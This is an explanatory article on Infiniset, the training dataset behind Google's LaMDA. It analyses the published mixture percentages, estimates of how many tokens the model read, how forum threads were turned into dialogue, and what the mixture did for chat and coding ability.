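# Infiniset: the training data behind Google's LaMDA

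## What Infiniset was and what Google published about it

Infiniset is the collection of text that Google used to train LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a family of conversational language models from the early 2020s. It contains 1.56 trillion words. Half of the mixture is dialogue from public internet forums, and the rest comes from web pages, programming sites and the English Wikipedia. Google never released the collection, and nearly all public knowledge of it comes from a few sentences in the company's January 2022 research paper, *LaMDA*, by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues.

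Google had announced the model eight months earlier in *LaMDA*, a blog post of May 2021, which traced it to the company's chatbot research of the year before and stressed that "unlike most other language models, LaMDA was trained on dialogue". The model soon became a common research tool within Google. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, mention its use in program synthesis (writing code from a description), style transfer and BIG-bench, a large collaborative test of language models. *Google LaMDA LLM*, a page on the independent website gwern.net, describes it as a standard testbed for Google's work on scaling, and adds that the company at first did not let its researchers name the model in their papers. Infiniset was therefore used to train the model behind a number of published results that have little to do with chat. The wider public heard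 of LaMDA in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that it was sentient, which Google and most researchers denied.

LaMDA reached ordinary users through Bard, Google's competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced the chatbot in February 2023 and said it would start on a "lightweight" LaMDA, a much smaller version that needed less computing power. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March. By 10 May it had moved the service to PaLM 2, which Hsiao (2023), in *What's ahead for Bard*, called "a far more capable large language model", so LaMDA ran the public product for less than two months. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024, as Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini*. Paying subscribers to the app have had Gemini 4 Argon since October 2026, according to Google's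 *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

### Pretraining, tokens, mixtures and fine-tuning

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) compares a language model to a "prediction engine" that builds a response one word at a time, choosing each from the words that are likely to come next. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Google trained versions of LaMDA with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters.

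Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this with the next stretch. Developers can use trillions of words because the text itself supplies the correct continuation, so nobody has to label it. The choice of text matters a great deal because the model learns the patterns in it. From enough forum threads, it learns that replies tend to follow questions, and from enough programming tutorials, that a description of a task tends to come before the code for it.

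LaMDA predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google split Infiniset into tokens with the SentencePiece software library, using a method called byte pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was about 32,000 tokens for LaMDA. Common words become single tokens, while rare names and fragments of code break into several. Infiniset's 1.56 trillion words became 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 tokens per word.

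A large training set usually has several sources, and its developers decide how much each one contributes. Suppose a developer has stored 90 billion tokens of web pages and 10 billion tokens of an encyclopedia. The corpus size, the amount of text in storage, is 100 billion tokens. Although the encyclopedia is only a tenth of that text, the developer may draw half of all training examples from it. That share is the encyclopedia's mixture weight. If training stops after 40 billion tokens, that is the number of tokens read, and 20 billion of them come from the encyclopedia. One complete reading of a source is called a pass, or epoch. The model has therefore made two passes over the encyclopedia but has processed less than a quarter of the web pages.

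Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Thoppilan and colleagues pretrained the largest LaMDA model for 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, then fine-tuned it for 36 hours on 64 chips, which is roughly one six-hundredth of the chip time. The model before fine-tuning is called LaMDA-PT, for "pretrained", and it shows the effects of training on Infiniset most directly.

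The fine-tuning data came mostly from paid crowdworkers. They held 6,400 conversations with the model for other workers to rate on quality, and another 8,000 for ratings on safety. The model learned to predict these ratings so it could discard its own unsafe candidate replies and rank the rest. The team then used the model to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from Infiniset, the pretraining data, and trained it on the best 800,000. On a benchmark of short conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.2% of LaMDA-PT's replies to make sense in context, against 92.3% for the finished LaMDA.

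### The published description

The dataset appears in two places in the paper. Section 3, on pretraining, gives the totals without using the name Infiniset. The name and the list of sources come in Appendix E, an entry of six sentences. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, the dataset consists of:

- 2.97 billion documents
- 1.12 billion dialogues, which contain 13.39 billion utterances (an utterance is one message or turn in a dialogue)
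- 1.56 trillion words in total, or 2.81 trillion tokens

More than 90% of it is in English. Appendix E divides the composition among six sources.

| Source | Share | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue from public forums | 50% | Conversations from online forums, where people post messages and reply to one another. The paper names no forum. |
| C4 | 12.5% | The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a public Google dataset of filtered web pages from an April 2019 crawl. |
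| Code documents from programming sites | 12.5% | Pages from question-and-answer sites, tutorials and similar sites about programming. |
| Wikipedia (English) | 12.5% | Articles from the English-language encyclopedia. |
| English web documents | 6.25% | Other web pages in English, with no further description. |
| Non-English web documents | 6.25% | Web pages in other languages, which the paper does not list. |

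C4 is the only ready-made dataset in the table. It is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. *Understanding LLMs* (2024), a survey of how developers train language models, lists it among four commonly used filtered datasets from that source. The appendix's examples for the programming row are sites where people discuss and explain code, so much of this text is probably ordinary prose with code inside it rather than finished software.

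The language figures are reasonably consistent. If the 6.25% for non-English web pages and the "over 90%" for English measure the same thing, non-English text elsewhere can make up at most another 3.75% of the dataset. Most of that would have to be in the forum and programming material, since C4 and the Wikipedia portion are in English.

Commentators took different views of this description after Bard made it newsworthy. Search Engine Journal's *Google Bard AI*, written for people who run websites, criticized how little is known about where the data came from. Information Age's *Google denies training its AI with your emails* gave Google some credit for having "at least partially described" the set, at a time when researchers were protesting that they could not find out what the new chatbots had been trained on. Both views are fair, because the paper gives the kinds of text and their proportions,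 but the only sources a reader could look at are C4 and Wikipedia, which together make up a quarter of the mixture.

### Why Google mixed dialogue with other text

In 2022 Infiniset's mixture was unusual both for a general language model and for a chatbot. General language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learned mainly from documents, and Google's 2021 blog post distinguished LaMDA from them by its training on dialogue. The paper instead contrasts LaMDA with earlier chatbots that were pretrained on dialogue alone, and cites Meena and BlenderBot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, Google's own predecessor to LaMDA, which was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that Facebook pretrained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit.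 Infiniset has about 39 times as many words as Meena's training set, and by the LaMDA paper's percentages half of the mixture is not conversation.

Thoppilan and colleagues say they chose this composition to get "a more robust performance on dialog tasks" while keeping the model's ability to do other things, such as writing code. They also count it as a benefit that LaMDA can serve as a general language model before any fine-tuning. Google's researchers did use it that way, including for program synthesis, which is decent evidence that the non-dialogue half of the data partly served its purpose. The paper's sample conversations are weaker evidence. In one of them, LaMDA writes a sound Python function for reversing a string, but its C++ version leaves out the code that does the reversing.

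Google had an aim in choosing 50% dialogue, but the LaMDA paper does not show that 50% served that aim better than 30% or 70% would have. It also does not show whether the dialogue made the model worse at other language tasks, a question that the last sentence of Appendix E leaves to "future work."

### What the totals imply

Google's published totals for Infiniset are 13.39 billion utterances and 1.12 billion dialogues, an average of about 12 utterances per dialogue. That average could come from mostly medium-length conversations or from many two-message exchanges and some very long threads.

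The length of an utterance is harder to get at, because the paper does not report how many of the 1.56 trillion words belong to dialogues. Call that fraction *d*. The average utterance then has

*d* × 1.56 trillion ÷ 13.39 billion ≈ 117 × *d* words.

If half of the words in Infiniset are dialogue, the average utterance is about 58 words long. If a quarter are, it is about 29. Even if every word were dialogue, the average could not exceed 117.

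BlenderBot's data allows a rough comparison. Its 1.5 billion Reddit comments contain 56.8 billion tokens, or about 38 tokens each, which is normally fewer than 38 words. Utterances of 58 words would be much longer. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because people write more on some forums than on others and BlenderBot's comments were filtered, but it is a reason to be careful with the 58-word figure. That figure holds only if "50% dialogs data" means half of the stored words, which the next section examines.

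## What the percentages measure and how much text the model read

The estimate of 58 words per utterance assumes that "50% dialogs data" is a share of the words Google stored. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which tested a LaMDA model on reasoning about other people's thoughts, also treats the figure this way, describing the forum dialogues as "50% of the dataset". But the six percentages in Appendix E could instead be mixture weights, the shares of training examples that Google drew from each source. Thoppilan and colleagues do not state which they mean. A count in an earlier Google paper nearly settles the question.

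### Why the percentages are probably mixture weights

In August 2021, five months before the LaMDA paper, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested how well language models write short Python programs. The largest model, which the paper does not name, had 137 billion parameters, the same number as the largest LaMDA. The paper reports that its pretraining dataset contained 2.97 billion documents and 2.81 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000. Google later published the same totals for Infiniset, so the two datasets are almost certainly the same.

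Austin and colleagues also counted one part of the collection. Web pages that contain both code and text, such as question-and-answer sites and tutorials, came to 13.8 million documents and 18.7 billion tokens. As a share of all stored tokens, that is

18.7 billion ÷ 2.81 trillion ≈ 0.67%.

Appendix E gives programming sites 12.5%. An eighth of 2.81 trillion tokens would be 351 billion, nearly 19 times the amount that Austin and colleagues counted. The share by documents is also far below 12.5%, since 13.8 million is less than half a percent of 2.97 billion. If both papers describe the same pages, 12.5% cannot be their share of the stored text, but it can easily be their mixture weight, because a developer can sample a small source as often as desired. Austin and colleagues say the training set "somewhat oversampled" pages with code, meaning that these pages appeared in training more often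 than their share of the collection. A factor of 19 is much more than "somewhat" implies, and this discrepancy is the weakest part of the match between the two papers.

Wikipedia's size supports the same conclusion without relying on that paper. If 12.5% were Wikipedia's share of the stored text, Wikipedia would account for 195 billion of Infiniset's 1.56 trillion words. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on another Google language model of the period, puts its Wikipedia text at 3 billion tokens. A word normally takes at least one token, so that is at most about 3 billion words, or one sixty-fifth of the 195 billion. LaMDA's smaller vocabulary would have split the same articles into more tokens, but the number of words would have been the same.

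The percentages also look like chosen settings, since all of them are multiples of one sixteenth. People who set weights by hand often pick round fractions, while text gathered from the web rarely comes in such even amounts. The pattern proves little by itself, because a team could also get round shares by trimming its large sources, but trimming could not make Wikipedia 65 times larger.

This inference, which Google has not confirmed, assumes that the "code documents" in Appendix E are roughly the pages that Austin and colleagues counted, and that all six percentages measure the same thing. The first assumption matters less because of the Wikipedia comparison, which contradicts the idea that the percentages measure storage even if the two papers defined programming pages differently. The second is hard to doubt, since the six figures appear in one list and add up to 100%.

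Nobody outside Google knows how much dialogue Infiniset contains. One source with a 12.5% weight held only 0.67% of the tokens, so a 50% weight is a poor guide to the size of the forum data. The number of dialogues doesn't settle the question either. The 1.12 billion dialogues are 38% of the 2.97 billion documents if Google counted them as documents, or 27% of documents and dialogues combined if it counted them separately.

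If Infiniset's utterances averaged about 38 tokens, like the Reddit comments in BlenderBot's training data, the 13.39 billion utterances would hold about 509 billion tokens, or 18% of the collection. That length is only an assumption, so the true share could be well above or below 18%.

On this reading, the 6.25% for non-English web pages would also be a weight, while "over 90%" English describes the stored dataset. Subtracting 6.25% from the remaining 10% would therefore not give a 3.75% limit on non-English text in the other sources.

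### Four figures for the tokens read

The number of tokens that the 137-billion-parameter model read is a separate question from the size of the collection, and Thoppilan and colleagues do not answer it directly. Their appendix does give the ingredients of an answer. It lists "3M" steps (adjustments of the parameters) for the largest model, with a batch of 256,000 tokens for each step, which makes

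3 million × 256,000 = 768 billion tokens.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower figure of 674 billion tokens, in an appendix that lists the training tokens for each of the models it compares. Maarten Bosma and Ed Chi worked on both this paper and the LaMDA paper, so the group was well placed to know the figure.

Rounding may explain most of the gap between these two figures. At 256,000 tokens per batch, 674 billion tokens take about 2.6 million steps, which a table could round to "3M". The LaMDA paper gives more precise step counts for its smaller models, and for those the two sources agree well. The 2-billion-parameter model trained for 501,000 steps, or about 128 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained for 521,000 steps, or about 133 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues list 137 billion and 132 billion tokens for the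 LaMDA models closest in size.

The lowest figure, 168 billion tokens, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that argued that the large models of the time had read too little text for their size. Its opening table cites the LaMDA paper for the figure but does not show how it was calculated. At 256,000 tokens per step, 168 billion tokens would take about 656,000 steps, far fewer than 3 million.

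A fourth figure follows from the amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues use a common approximation, which they credit to earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller calculations, such as part of the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, but it is usually close for a model of this size.

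LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, so training it takes about 822 billion operations per token. In a section on energy use, Thoppilan and colleagues report that pretraining took 3.55 × 10²³ operations. Dividing this by the operations per token gives about 432 billion tokens.

### Which figures fit the hardware

All four can be checked against the reported hardware, because the speed of the 1,024 chips limits how many tokens the model could have processed in 57.7 days.

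The LaMDA paper is slightly confusing about that speed. It says training "achieved 123 TFLOPS/sec with 56.5% FLOPS utilization", which could mean that each chip actually performed 123 trillion operations per second. Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, the chip's technical documentation, gives that figure as the peak, so the actual speed was 56.5% of it, or about 69 trillion. Thoppilan and colleagues calculate their total the same way in the energy section.

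At full peak speed, with no time lost to moving data between chips, the machines could have performed

1,024 × 123 trillion × 57.7 days ≈ 6.28 × 10²³ operations,

which is enough for about 764 billion tokens. The 768 billion from the step count is just above this ceiling. Real training runs do not come close to the ceiling, so the published steps, batch size, chips and days cannot all be right for the largest model. The table below repeats the test for each figure, and for a reading of the entire collection.

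| Tokens read | Basis | Days needed at 56.5% of peak | Share of peak needed to finish in 57.7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 billion | Hoffmann and colleagues | 22 | 22% |
| 432 billion | Reported operations ÷ (6 × parameters) | 58 | 57% |
| 674 billion | Wei and colleagues | 90 | 88% |
| 768 billion | 3 million steps × 256,000 tokens | 103 | 101% |
| 2.81 trillion | The whole of Infiniset | 376 | 368% |

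The 432 billion figure necessarily fits, because it was calculated from the same chips, days and speed. A Google benchmark gives it some outside support. *GSPMD* (2021) describes the software that divided LaMDA's calculations among the chips, and reports tests on a model with 64 layers and the same width as LaMDA. On the same number of chips, that model took 6.31 seconds to process a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. At that pace, it would read about 414 billion tokens in 57.7 days.

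The benchmark also ran at 56.5% of peak. Thoppilan and colleagues cite it when they give the same figure for LaMDA, so they may have taken the number from the benchmark instead of measuring it during training. If so, the 432 billion and the 414 billion are not independent estimates.

The 674 billion figure has the best source but is hard to reconcile with the hardware. It would require the chips to run at 88% of peak speed, while the best result for any large model of this type in *GSPMD* was 62.7%. The 57.7 days may cover only part of the training. Another row of the LaMDA paper's table has a similar problem, which makes an error in the times more plausible. By the same rule, the 2-billion-parameter model needed about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for its 501,000 steps, but its 64 chips could have performed only 1.0 × 10²¹ in the 1.5 days listed.

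This evidence most reasonably suggests that the model read roughly 400 to 700 billion tokens. The best single estimate is 674 billion, because it comes from people close to the project and agrees with the step counts of the smaller models. The 768 billion figure is possible only if training took longer, or used more chips, than Google reported. The hardware could easily have processed 168 billion tokens, but that figure implies less than 40% of the computation Google reported, and nobody has published a derivation for it.

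### Corpus size mistaken for tokens read

None of these figures is close to 2.81 trillion, the number sometimes given for the amount of text LaMDA trained on. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 2.81 trillion for LaMDA under "Data/Tokens", next to the 3 million steps. The same column has 300 billion for DeepMind's Gopher and 780 billion for Google's PaLM, which are the numbers of tokens those models read, so a reader would conclude that LaMDA read more than nine times as much as Gopher. But at the reported speed, a single pass over Infiniset would have taken more than a year.

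The mix-up changes how LaMDA compares with other models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, and they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. If LaMDA had been trained on all 2.81 trillion tokens, it would have had about the same ratio and would look like an early model that fit their advice. At 674 billion tokens, it had about five per parameter.

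Two other surveys, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), avoid this error. Both list 768 billion tokens, the published number of training steps multiplied by the batch size. This figure does measure how much text the model read, though it is probably somewhat too high.

Google routinely collected far more text than it used to train a model. Du and colleagues say they switched off a common safeguard against overfitting when they trained GLaM because the available tokens were "much greater" in number than those the model processed.

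*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, a version of LaMDA-PT fine-tuned to follow instructions. It puts LaMDA-PT's pretraining data at 2.49 trillion tokens, 11% less than the other two papers report, and does not explain the difference. The researchers may have used a different version of the collection or counted it in another way. The difference does not affect the case for mixture weights, because the code pages would still be only 0.75% of the smaller total.

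### How many times the model read each source

Mixture weights and tokens read together show how the training treated each source. At 674 billion tokens, a weight of 12.5% means that the model read about 84 billion tokens from the programming sites. Google had only 18.7 billion such tokens in storage, so the model made

84 billion ÷ 18.7 billion ≈ 4.5 passes

over them. The calculation assumes that the weights stayed the same throughout training and that examples from different sources had similar lengths.

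Wikipedia had the same weight but much less text. If it contained 3 billion tokens, as in GLaM's version, the model would have read it 28 times. LaMDA's tokenizer would have produced more tokens from the same articles, perhaps up to 5.4 billion at Infiniset's average of 1.8 per word, which would lower the number to about 16. C4 is far larger, commonly quoted at about 156 billion tokens. That count used a different tokenizer, but it would mean the model read only about half of C4.

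| | 168 billion tokens read | 432 billion tokens read | 674 billion tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from each source with a 12.5% weight | 21 billion | 54 billion | 84 billion |
| Passes over programming pages | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Passes over Wikipedia | 4 to 7 | 10 to 18 | 16 to 28 |
| Passes over C4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The absolute numbers depend heavily on which total is right, but the order of the sources does not. In every column, the model read Wikipedia several times and only part of C4, although Appendix E lists both at 12.5%.

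These repeats also reduce the amount of distinct text that the model read. Of the 674 billion tokens, about 146 billion would be second or later readings of Wikipedia and the programming pages. If the 674 billion figure is right, that leaves at most 528 billion tokens of distinct text, so the largest LaMDA model read no more than about 19% of Infiniset.

Dialogue had a weight of 50%, so 337 billion of the 674 billion tokens the model read were dialogue. We can't tell how many passes that was, because Google did not publish the size of the dialogue data in tokens. If the utterances averaged 25 tokens, the model read all of them about once, and if they averaged 38, as BlenderBot's Reddit comments did, it read about two thirds of them.

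## How forum threads become training dialogue, and what the mixture did for the model

Dialogue probably made up half of LaMDA's pretraining data, but forum threads branch, with several replies to one message and more replies under each of those, so Google had to turn them into linear sequences. The company has never confirmed how it did this for Infiniset. The closest documented method is the one it used for Meena, its 2020 chatbot, and at least four of Meena's researchers also worked on LaMDA.

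### From a thread to a dialogue

Adiwardana and colleagues treat a thread as a tree, with the first message as the root and each reply as a child of the message it answers. Any path down the tree counts as a conversation. Each message on the path becomes a response for the model to predict, with up to seven of the messages before it as context.

Suppose Ana asks a baking forum why her bread won't rise (message A). Ben asks how warm her kitchen is (B), Ana answers that it's about 16 degrees (C), and Ben suggests a warmer spot for the dough (D). Chloe also replies to Ben's question, saying her dough rises in a cold kitchen if she leaves it overnight (E). An account named recipe_bot answers Ana's first message with a link (F), and Dev thanks it (G).

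Google filtered Meena's messages before using them. It removed a message if any of these conditions held:

- The message had fewer than 2 or more than 128 tokens.
- Less than 70% of its characters were letters.
- It contained a web address.
- The author's username contained "bot".
- The same message appeared more than 100 times.
- It repeated much of the message it replied to.
- A commercial classifier rated it as potentially unsafe or offensive.

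Message F breaks the rules on web addresses and usernames. Google also dropped everything below a removed message, so Dev's thanks are removed too. The five remaining messages form two complete paths, A–B–C–D and A–B–E, and give four training examples.

| Context | Response to predict |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| A, B | C |
| A, B, C | D |
| A, B | E |

In the last example, Chloe answers a question that Ben asked Ana. As a side effect of the method, messages by three people read like a chat between two.

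For Meena, this process produced 867 million examples. If Google started from the same method for LaMDA, it must have changed some details, because Meena's examples have at most eight messages and Infiniset's dialogues average about 12 utterances. Either Google counted whole paths before cutting them into examples, or it dropped the eight-message limit. The models' designs make dropping the limit plausible. Meena had one component for processing the context and another for generating the response, each with room for 128 tokens. LaMDA processes a single sequence and learns to predict every token in it, so a long path doesn't have to be cut into shorter examples.

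The method also affects what Infiniset's totals mean. The baking thread has five surviving messages, but its two paths together contain seven utterances because A and B appear in both. If Google counted each path as a dialogue, some of the 13.39 billion utterances are repeats.

### What the model did before fine-tuning

Thoppilan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge replies from both LaMDA-PT, the model before fine-tuning, and the finished LaMDA on several measures.

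| Measure | What it counts | LaMDA-PT | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Replies that make sense in context and do not contradict anything earlier | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | Sensible replies that fit this context in particular, unlike "Me too" | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | Specific replies that are also witty, insightful, unexpected or likely to arouse curiosity | 15.8% | 25.7% |
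| Safety | Replies that violate none of Google's safety objectives, which cover harms such as dangerous advice and unfair bias | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | Replies supported by an authoritative source, as a share of those that make claims about the outside world | 57.9% | 73.2% |

The first three measures use the Mini-Turing Benchmark, a set of 1,477 short conversations built by the Meena team. The safety test uses conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad replies, so 88.0% is not the rate to expect in an ordinary chat.

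A sensibleness score of 80.2% is less impressive than it looks, because Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program that scored 70% by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Specificity is the harder test, and the trivial program scored zero on it. People who replied to the same conversations in the Meena team's evaluation were specific 69% of the time, well above LaMDA-PT's score.

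More parameters helped only a little. LaMDA-PT with 2 billion parameters scored 76.6% on sensibleness, 3.6 points below the version with 137 billion. Fine-tuning on a modest amount of rated conversation, along with some filtering of replies, made much more difference. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on specificity and beat the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT on every measure in the table except groundedness.

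The model's replies are better evidence that the forum data influenced it. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a single greeting in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest. When a user asked how tall it was, LaMDA-PT didn't give its height. It replied that it was the highest peak on Earth, asked whether the user expected it to hand over its "vitals", and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The fine-tuned model answered that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level.

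Other replies sound even more like a comment section. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, LaMDA-PT answered, "Why was it removed?", a question people write under deleted posts. It called another questioner a troll. The researchers picked these examples to show what fine-tuning fixed, so we can't tell from them how often such replies occurred.

LaMDA-PT stayed in character fairly well. Crowdworkers judged that 85% of its messages as Mount Everest fit the role, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned model, but that only 18% were helpful, compared with 65%. Even the fine-tuned model sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that it was reverting to what most of its training data contains, "people acting as people (and not as mountains)".

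"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" gives a similar explanation for why safety scores improved little with model size. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, which included both safe and unsafe examples. If Google ran Meena's safety classifier over Infiniset's forums, the classifier missed some unsafe text.

### Using the forum dialogue a second time

Google later selected the better part of Infiniset's dialogue for fine-tuning. The messages had to be rated first, and there were millions of them, too many for crowdworkers, so the team trained LaMDA to score replies as well as write them. Each training example contained a context, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and the crowdworkers' rating. To score a new reply, the model takes the same kind of sequence without the rating and assigns a probability to each possible rating.

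The team scored 2.5 million turns this way, about one for every 5,400 utterances in Infiniset. It kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA to produce those replies from their contexts.

The filter rejected 68% of the sample, but that figure depends on where the team set its cut-offs. A good reply can also fail for being dull, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the forum text was bad. The scores also came from a model, which could have picked up the mistakes and tastes of the crowdworkers it learned from.

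This second use is a practical benefit of storing so much dialogue, since a developer can discard most of a sample and still have enough. The size of the benefit is unclear because the published results combine the training on selected dialogue with the filtering and ranking of candidate replies. Together, these steps raised specificity from 49.8% to 77.1% and safety from 88.0% to 94.6%, before the team taught the model to look up facts with a search tool.

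### Writing code

The other aim of the mixture was to keep abilities that have little to do with chat. The best evidence comes from Austin and colleagues, whose 137-billion-parameter model was almost certainly trained on Infiniset. They wrote MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks for beginners, and used 500 of them as the main test. For each task, the prompt contained a few solved examples, a description of the new task and three tests that the program had to pass, and the model wrote 80 programs.

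For 59.6% of the tasks, at least one of the 80 programs passed all three tests. Only about 17% of all the programs were correct, so a single attempt would usually have failed. The tests were also somewhat lenient. The researchers wrote harder ones for 50 of the tasks. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests, and 29 still counted as solved under the harder ones.

These were good results for a model that had not trained on collections of source code. They could be misleading if the training data contained the answers, so Austin and colleagues searched the pretraining documents for lines from the reference solutions. Only 32 of the 974 problems had more than half of their lines in any one document, and 91.5% had just one or two matching lines.

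But this search left out the conversational data and everything not in English. Half of the model's training examples came from forum dialogue, and people do post solutions to beginners' exercises on forums. The search is good evidence about the web pages and tutorials, but not about the largest part of the mixture. If Google applied Meena's rule on letters to Infiniset, the rule would have removed many messages that consist mostly of code, which would reduce the risk.

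One of the MBPP experiments does involve dialogue. People gave the model short hints about what was wrong with its programs, and it tried again. The share of problems it solved rose from 30% with no feedback to 65% after four turns. Training on forum threads, where people often correct each other's code, may have helped the model use the hints. But the researchers did not test a model trained on less dialogue, which might have used them just as well.

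### Whether the dialogue share helped

None of these results isolates the effect of the dialogue. That would require comparing two models that differ only in how much dialogue they were trained on, and Google has not published such a comparison. Two other models come closest to providing one.

Meena is the first, because its makers tested it on the same 1,477 conversations. They averaged sensibleness and specificity into one score. Meena reached 74% with nearly the same method of choosing replies that LaMDA-PT used, which samples several candidates from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step and keeps the most probable. LaMDA-PT's average is

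(80.2 + 49.8) ÷ 2 = 65.0%.

Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained only on conversation, did better at short chats than a model with 137 billion parameters for which half the training text was not conversation. At face value, this is evidence for using more dialogue, and it does not support Google's claim that the mixture was good for conversation. The nine-point gap is also large compared with the variation between repeated tests of Meena, which had a standard deviation of 2 points.

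The comparison has serious problems, though. Different crowdworkers rated the two models, possibly by different standards, since LaMDA's raters could answer "maybe" and the team counted that as a no. Meena picked from 20 candidates and LaMDA-PT from 16. Meena's conversations had been through the seven filters, and nobody outside Google knows how clean Infiniset's were. The difference in size is also misleading, because the smaller Meena was trained on its whole dataset of conversations 164 times over, about 10 trillion tokens with repeats, and its training used roughly half as much chip time as LaMDA's.

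The second comparison is about general language ability. Most models in Google's GLaM family use only some of their parameters for each token, but Du and colleagues also trained a "dense" version that uses all of them, for comparison. It has 137 billion parameters, 64 layers and the same internal dimensions as LaMDA, so the two models have essentially the same shape but different training data.

Dialogue made up about 30% of GLaM's training mixture, compared with 50% of Infiniset. Social media conversations, including the data from Meena, had a weight of 28% in GLaM's mixture, and forums had 2%. The rest of the two mixtures also differed. Books had a weight of 20% in GLaM's but do not appear in Infiniset's list, and programming sites made up 12.5% of Infiniset.

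Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT on many of the same benchmarks for their paper on FLAN. The table gives some of the zero-shot scores, where the model gets a task without solved examples.

| Benchmark | Task | LaMDA-PT | Dense GLaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 21.9 | 64.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer people's search queries from memory | 3.2 | 17.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a passage | 57.0 | 76.9 |
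| OpenBookQA | Choose the answer to a science question | 41.8 | 52.0 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending for a short story | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| ARC-easy | Choose the answer to an easier school science question | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| RTE | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 73.3 | 50.5 |

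On 18 of the benchmarks that both papers used, dense GLaM did better on nine, LaMDA-PT did better on seven, and they tied on two. GLaM led by wide margins on all four tasks that required writing out an answer. On the 14 that required choosing between options, LaMDA-PT led on seven and GLaM on five.

Much of LaMDA-PT's gap in question answering probably comes from the form of its answers. On another version of TriviaQA, it scored 18.4 with no examples in the prompt and 55.1 with ten. Ten examples cannot teach a model that much trivia, so LaMDA-PT must have already stored many of the answers and failed to give them in the expected form. A model trained on forums might well answer a trivia question with a chatty sentence, which this benchmark would mark as wrong. If so, the dialogue data affected how the model phrased its answers more than which facts it learned, but neither paper tests this.

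The procedures differed in other ways. Wei and colleagues used prompts written for GPT-3 without adapting them to LaMDA-PT. They had the model choose the most likely token at each step, whereas GLaM's written answers came from a search that tracked four candidate sequences. GLaM also had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times the size of LaMDA's. Some scores vary erratically even among models of the same family. On RTE, the dense GLaM model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.8, while the one with 137 billion scored 50.5, no better than guessing. LaMDA-PT's big lead on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence about Infiniset.

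The two sets of scores fairly safely rule out a general collapse in performance, since a model that got half of its training examples from forums could still compete with a similar model on many reading and reasoning tasks. The scores don't show whether it would have done better with 30% dialogue or with none.

The way Google chose GLaM's mixture may be more informative than the scores. Du and colleagues weighted each source by how well it performed in a smaller model, while keeping small sources from being repeated too often. Conversations got 28% of the mixture, although they made up only about a ninth of the stored tokens, while news got 2% despite having nearly four times as much text. So a team building a general language model rather than a chatbot still found conversation worth a large share. This is the best published hint that Infiniset's dialogue was useful beyond chat, but it is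 only a hint, because the paper does not give results for each source, and forums, which GLaM's mixture counted separately from social media conversations, got just 2%.

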